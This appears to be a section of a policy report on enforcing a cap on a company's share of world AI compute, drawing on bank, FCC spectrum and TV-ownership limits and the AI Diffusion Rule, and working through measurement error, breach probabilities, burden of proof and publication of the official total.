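Company C's chips are all in the right buildings, but nobody appears to be using 300,000 of them. They could be idle, or C could have left a customer or one of its own research teams out of its records. If the buildings are drawing nearly full power, the chips are probably not idle. The missing user could matter more than C, since a developer already known to use 1.8 million chips would see its share rise from 22% to 26% if it were also using these.

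The smaller owners have the opposite problem, with 200,000 registered chips that no data center has reported. Some may be in sites too small to report. Others may have gone to a new owner, perhaps Company B, or to a smuggler.

The registry and data center totals differ by only about 1%, because B's surplus and the small owners' deficit partly cancel. A regulator that compared only totals would have missed both. All the reports also need to use the same date. Otherwise, a chip that a seller ships on June 29 and a buyer receives on July 3 could appear twice or not at all.

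### The bank limit and its published total

US law already limits shares in other industries. In banking, a financial company can't merge with or take over another if the resulting company would have more than 10% of all financial companies' liabilities (Federal Reserve, *Announcement of Financial Sector Liabilities*, 2024). The Federal Reserve publishes the total of those liabilities by July 1 each year. For the year to June 2027 it is $23,847,731,488,000, according to Govly, a site that summarizes government notices, so the limit is about $2.38 trillion, which any bank can compare with its own accounts.

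The Federal Reserve's wording applies the limit only to mergers and acquisitions, although PolicyRisk's *New Cap Bars Banks From Topping $2.38 Trillion* (2026) summarizes it as a ban on companies that "merge or grow" past 10%. A bank can therefore pass 10% by attracting more deposits without breaking the limit. A compute cap with the same wording would miss most growth, because AI companies grow mainly by buying or renting new chips rather than by taking each other over.

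The method of calculating the total wouldn't transfer well either. PolicyRisk's *Fed Caps Bank Mergers at 10% of $23 Trillion Debt Pile* (2025) reports that the total for the year to June 2026 was an average of liabilities in 2023 and 2024. Using old figures does little harm in banking, where the published total rose by only about 3% the following year, but the world's compute grows much faster. The average of the year-end totals for 2024 and 2025 is about 13.4 million H100e, and on the bank timetable it would apply until June 2027. A company with 3 million H100e at the end of 2026 would appear to have 22% of the world's compute, when the actual total would be roughly 50 million and its true share 6%.

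### Leases under the spectrum screen

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms and broadcasting, tracks how much radio spectrum each mobile carrier holds. If a deal would take a carrier's holdings in a given area above a threshold called the "spectrum screen", the FCC looks more closely at the effect on competition.

The screen counts long-term leases as part of a company's holdings, much as a cap on compute should. The FCC applied it this way when T-Mobile wanted to lease more spectrum in 2020. A stricter FCC rule applied to licenses in the valuable 600 MHz band. For six years after a license was first issued, its holder couldn't sell it, or lease it long term, to a company that would then hold a third or more of the suitable spectrum.

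But a screen only triggers a review, which can end in approval. The FCC let T-Mobile merge with Sprint even though, according to comments by T-Mobile's rival AT&T (2020), the merged company would exceed the screen in areas containing 82% of the US population. A compute screen might stop very few companies if regulators had the same discretion.

The FCC later raised the screen from 240 to 250 MHz. AT&T presumed that the change had still increased T-Mobile's counted holdings relative to the screen. Something similar could happen with compute if the regulator started counting a new type of chip and one company owned most of those chips. That company's share would rise along with the world total.

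### The television cap and its discount

Until August 2026, the FCC also limited how much of the national audience one owner of television stations could reach. The number of households in the markets where the owner had stations could not exceed 39% of the country's television households.

The FCC at first limited the number of stations an owner could have. The limit was three in 1941 and had risen to 12 by 1984, according to its *Amendment of Section 73.3555(e) of the Commission's Rules* (2026). In 1985 the FCC added a limit on audience reach, because an owner could otherwise obey the limit on stations and still gain a huge audience by buying in the largest cities. A company could likewise obey a limit on the number of chips and still gain a lot of compute by buying the fastest ones.

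When applying its audience limit, the FCC counted only half the households for UHF stations, which broadcast on higher frequencies, because their analog signals reached fewer people. It still counted every household in full in the national total, so an owner with only UHF stations could reach 78% of the country and be counted as reaching 39%.

Digital broadcasting removed the technical reason for the discount in 2009. The FCC abolished the discount in 2016, restored it in 2017 and kept it until the end. According to a document on the Senate Commerce Committee's website, the discount let one company, Nexstar, expand to about 70% of households in 2019.

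A discount in a compute cap could remain in the same way after the reason for it has gone. If the rule counted chips used for advertising at half their value, a company with 40% of the world's compute, all officially for advertising, would appear to have 20%. It could later use the same chips to train frontier models. Any discount the regulator allows should expire after a year or two unless the regulator finds new evidence for it.

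In its July 2026 draft of the repeal, the FCC argued that audience reach doesn't necessarily measure a company's market power. Broadcasters had pointed out that a station reaches far more households than watch it. A company could make a similar argument against a cap on compute share, because the owner of the most chips doesn't always have the best models.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's percentages

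The AI Diffusion Rule's 7% limit applied to each country outside the United States and its 18 close allies. A trusted company could also place no more than 25% of its own compute in all those countries combined, and a trusted American company had to keep at least half of its compute in the United States. An American company with 4 million H100e could therefore have placed at most 2 million abroad, including at most 1 million outside the close allies.

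The rule measured compute in TPP and added up the chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. Unlike the spectrum screen, which counts leased spectrum, it left out rented chips. OpenAI owns almost no chips, so the total used to calculate its percentages would have been close to zero.

The 50% limit also applied only on the two reporting dates each year. A company could have exceeded it in March without breaking the rule if it was back under 50% by August. A share cap should cover the whole period between reports, or at least require companies to report their highest figure for that period.

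Nobody found out how well the percentages would work, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it (GAO, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, 2026). The rescission took effect on November 19, 2026.

### The probability of a breach

These laws all rely on quantities that are fairly easy to establish, such as a bank's liabilities, a carrier's licenses or a company's own chips. A regulator enforcing a cap on compute share would often have only an estimate, so it would need to know how likely the true share is to exceed the cap.

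Suppose the cap is 25%, the best estimate is 22%, and the estimate is about as uncertain as OpenAI's share was in the earlier calculation. There the top of the 90% interval was 2.13 times the bottom. The interval here would then run from about 15% to 32%. If proportional errors follow a bell curve, and the regulator has no other evidence, the probability of a breach is:

$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{1.645 \times \ln(\text{cap}/\text{estimate})}{e}\right)$$

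Here $\Phi$ is the fraction of a standard bell curve below a given point, and $e$ is half the natural logarithm of the ratio of the interval's top to its bottom. A ratio of 2.13 gives $e = 0.38$, or an error of about 38% either way on a logarithmic scale. The number inside the brackets is 1.645 × 0.128 / 0.38 = 0.55, so the probability of a breach is 29%.

If better records cut the error to 10%, the interval narrows to about 20–24% and the probability falls to 2%. The table gives results for other estimates.

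| Estimated share | 38% error | 20% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 8% | 0.3% | almost 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 3% | almost 0% |
| 22% | 29% | 15% | 2% |
| 24% | 43% | 37% | 25% |
| 25% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 28% | 69% | 82% | 97% |
| 30% | 79% | 93% | over 99% |

Better measurement does little to settle whether a company right at the cap has broken it, because even an excellent measurement might leave the chance of a breach near one-half. Google is close to the cap, since it owns about 25% of the world's compute according to Epoch AI's figures.

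Whether a 29% chance of a breach justifies action depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be. Suppose the regulator can stop a company from adding chips for three months, and judges that missing a real breach would be three times as harmful as stopping an innocent company. It should act whenever the probability of a breach exceeds 1 / (1 + 3), or 25%, so it would stop the company at 29% but not at 2%. A large fine or a forced sale does more damage if it is mistaken, so it should require much stronger evidence.

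### Who has to prove what

A law could require the regulator to be 95% sure of a breach before imposing a penalty, or it could require the company to show with 95% confidence that it complies. With an error of 38%, the regulator would penalize a company under the first rule only if its estimated share is above 36.6%, and under the second if it is above 17.1%. The next table gives the chance that the regulator would find a breach under each rule.

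| Who has the burden of proof, and the company's true share | 38% error | 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, true share 30% | 20% | 91% |
| Regulator, true share 20% | 0.5% | almost 0% |
| Company, true share 30% | 99% | almost 100% |
| Company, true share 20% | 75% | 2% |

With today's public evidence, a company with 30% of the world's compute would usually escape if the regulator had to prove the breach, and most companies with 20% would fail if they had to prove compliance. If estimates of compute share had an error of 10%, either rule would mostly get both cases right.

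A good reason to put some of the burden on the company is that it knows its chips and contracts far better than anyone else. If it could be penalized for staying silent, it would have a strong incentive to disclose them. But a company can't prove how many chips its rivals have. Even if it proved its own holdings exactly, the world total would still be uncertain. With the range used earlier, 12 to 20 million H100e, there would be about a 20% chance that a company estimated to hold 22% of the total was over the cap.

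It would be fairer to divide the burden of proof, with the company having to prove its own holdings and the regulator having to prove the world total. If the company withheld records, the regulator could use the top of its estimated range for the company's holdings. If the world total was uncertain, the regulator would use the top of its range for that total when imposing a penalty. This would give the company the benefit of the doubt, because a higher total makes its share smaller.

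### Warning levels

A warning level is a share below the cap at which the company has to provide more evidence. The regulator can set it where the chance of a breach reaches 5%, and add stronger measures as the probability rises. With a cap of 25%, the estimates that would trigger each measure are:

| Chance of breach | Measure | Estimate with 38% error | Estimate with 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
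| 5% | Monthly reports and inspections | 17.1% | 22.6% |
| 25% | Pause on adding chips | 21.4% | 24.0% |
| 95% | Fine or forced sale | 36.6% | 27.6% |

A company estimated at 22% would face a pause if the error were 38%, but would be below even the warning level if the error were 10%. A company that knows it is under the cap would therefore gain by giving the regulator good records, but a company secretly over it would prefer to keep the error large, so the reports and inspections at the warning level have to be compulsory.

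A warning level as low as 17.1% would burden companies far from the cap and might in practice become a second, lower cap. The regulator should publish the formula for the warning level and raise it as its measurements improve.

### Averaging over several quarters

The regulator could also judge a company by its average share over four quarters. This would stop a single badly timed delivery from causing a breach, but it would reduce measurement error less than one might expect.

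Averaging four quarterly estimates would halve the error from 38% to 19% if their errors were unrelated, but a regulator that misjudges how much power a company's chips use will probably make the same mistake every quarter. If half of the variance (the square of the error) comes from mistakes that persist, averaging cuts the error only to about 30%. The chance that a company estimated at 22% is over the cap then falls from 29% to 24%.

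Averaging also delays action against a company that is growing quickly. A company with 20% for three quarters and 36% in the fourth would average 24%, which complies. That is a serious gap in a cap meant to stop one developer from suddenly pulling ahead. An average helps protect against brief or doubtful breaches, but the law would still need a higher limit for any single quarter.

### Reviewing only large purchases

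Regulators apply limits on banks and mobile carriers mainly when those companies make a deal. A compute regulator could likewise review only large purchases and leases of chips. This would be cheaper than measuring every company each quarter and would let the regulator stop a breach before it happened. A company with 4.4 million of the world's 20 million H100e could add 800,000 newly made H100e before its share reached 25%, so a review could approve an order up to that size.

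But a company can divide a large purchase into small ones. If the regulator reviewed only orders of at least 50,000 H100e, the company could place 40 orders of 49,000 and reach 6.36 million of 21.96 million H100e, or 29%, without a review.

The AI Diffusion Rule addressed this in its exception for small orders. The exception counted everything a buyer's ultimate parent received in a calendar year, from all exporters combined, and required the buyer to notify BIS when the total reached the limit. A purchase review for compute should do the same, and should also count leases, as the spectrum screen does.

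Even a well-designed purchase review would miss breaches that occur without a purchase. An intercompany contract might end, or the regulator might discover chips that a company had bought years earlier. Purchase reviews therefore work best as a supplement to quarterly reports.

### When rivals shrink

Suppose a company has 4.8 million of the world's 20 million H100e, or 24%. Its rivals then scrap 1.5 million H100e of old chips and don't replace them. The total falls to 18.5 million and the company's share rises to 25.9%, although it has bought nothing.

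Under the television rule, an owner that exceeded the 39% cap by acquiring a station had two years to comply, but an owner that exceeded it through population growth didn't have to sell anything, according to the FCC's *National Broadcast Television Ownership Rules* (2007).

A permanent exemption would suit a compute cap less well. If the cap is meant to prevent dominance, a company with too much of the world's compute is a problem however it got there. But the company has done nothing wrong, so the remedy should be mild. The regulator could bar it from adding capacity, except to replace failed chips, until its share is back below 25%.

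The company will comply once its rivals' compute grows from 13.7 to 14.4 million H100e. That takes less than three weeks if their compute is growing 2.6-fold a year, and about six weeks if it is growing 1.5-fold. Even a company that had deliberately bought enough compute to reach 30% would be back at 25% after about three months at the faster rate. A two-year deadline would therefore be much too long for a cap on compute.

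If the rivals weren't growing, a pause would never end the breach, and the company would have to give up some chips. Selling 175,000 to its rivals would bring its share down to 25%. If it scrapped chips instead, it would need to scrap about 233,000, because scrapping also lowers the world total.

The milder treatment should apply only if the company didn't cause its rivals' losses. A cloud company that also develops AI could cancel a rival's lease and leave the chips idle. Those chips would count toward the cloud company's share under a cap on use. If the rule counted only busy chips, however, the total would fall, and the company might claim that its share had risen through no fault of its own.

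### Publishing and contesting the total

One public body should publish the official total, as the Federal Reserve does for banks. Otherwise every company would choose the estimate that suited it. In the United States, BIS would be a natural choice because it already collects TPP figures from exporters. It also planned to track publicly how close each country was to its limit under the AI Diffusion Rule. A separate statistical team within BIS could calculate the total, so that the officials who bring cases don't also choose the figure used to decide them.

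The regulator should publish the total every quarter, with its range and a breakdown by chip designer where that doesn't reveal company secrets. It could first publish a draft and allow a month for objections. After that, the total would be final for judging that quarter, even if later evidence improved the estimate. Otherwise, companies would face penalties for breaches that nobody could have known about at the time.

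A company planning a data center needs to know its limit further ahead. For companies trusted to operate in a particular country, the AI Diffusion Rule published a schedule of fixed limits, which rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100e) to 5,064 million in 2027 (about 320,000). A regulator could similarly forecast the world total and convert 25% of it into a fixed number of H100e, but the forecast could be wrong. If the regulator expected 45 million H100e and the actual total was 39 million, the limit would be 11.25 million, or 29% of the actual total.

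Companies should be able to contest the figures for both their own holdings and the world total. A company could challenge the figure for its holdings with serial numbers, contracts and power readings. Challenging the world total is harder, because most of the evidence belongs to its rivals. The company with 4.8 million H100e would have to show that the total was at least 19.2 million rather than 18.5 million. It could point to public evidence of chips the regulator had missed, such as some made in China. An independent expert or the company's outside lawyers could examine confidential records under a duty of secrecy.

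Every company near the cap benefits from a larger total, so the regulator should expect more objections that its total is too low than too high. Rivals and public interest groups should also be able to submit evidence, because the official total might gradually drift upward if only the companies under investigation took part.

The law also has to specify who can change the cap. Congress told the FCC in 2004 to set the TV ownership cap at 39%. The FCC (2026) voted in August to replace it with case-by-case review, arguing that it still had the power to change its own rule. A coalition that includes journalists' unions and the campaign group Free Press says this violated a clear instruction from Congress. *Coalition Asks Appeals Court to Block FCC's Repeal of TV Ownership Rule* (Butts, 2026) reports that the coalition asked the federal appeals court in San Francisco in late November to suspend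 the repeal. Cable and other pay-TV groups filed similar challenges in Washington, according to *As Expected, FCC Sued Over National TV Owner Cap Deletion* (Jacobson, 2026).

When the limit was still 35%, a court observed that if Congress wanted to stop the FCC from changing the number, it "need only have enshrined the 35% cap in the statute itself." A law on compute share could avoid a similar dispute by putting the percentage in the statute and letting the regulator update only the table of chips and the world total. Changing the unit or adding a discount can also move a company across the limit, so the law should require the same approval for those changes as for a change in the percentage.
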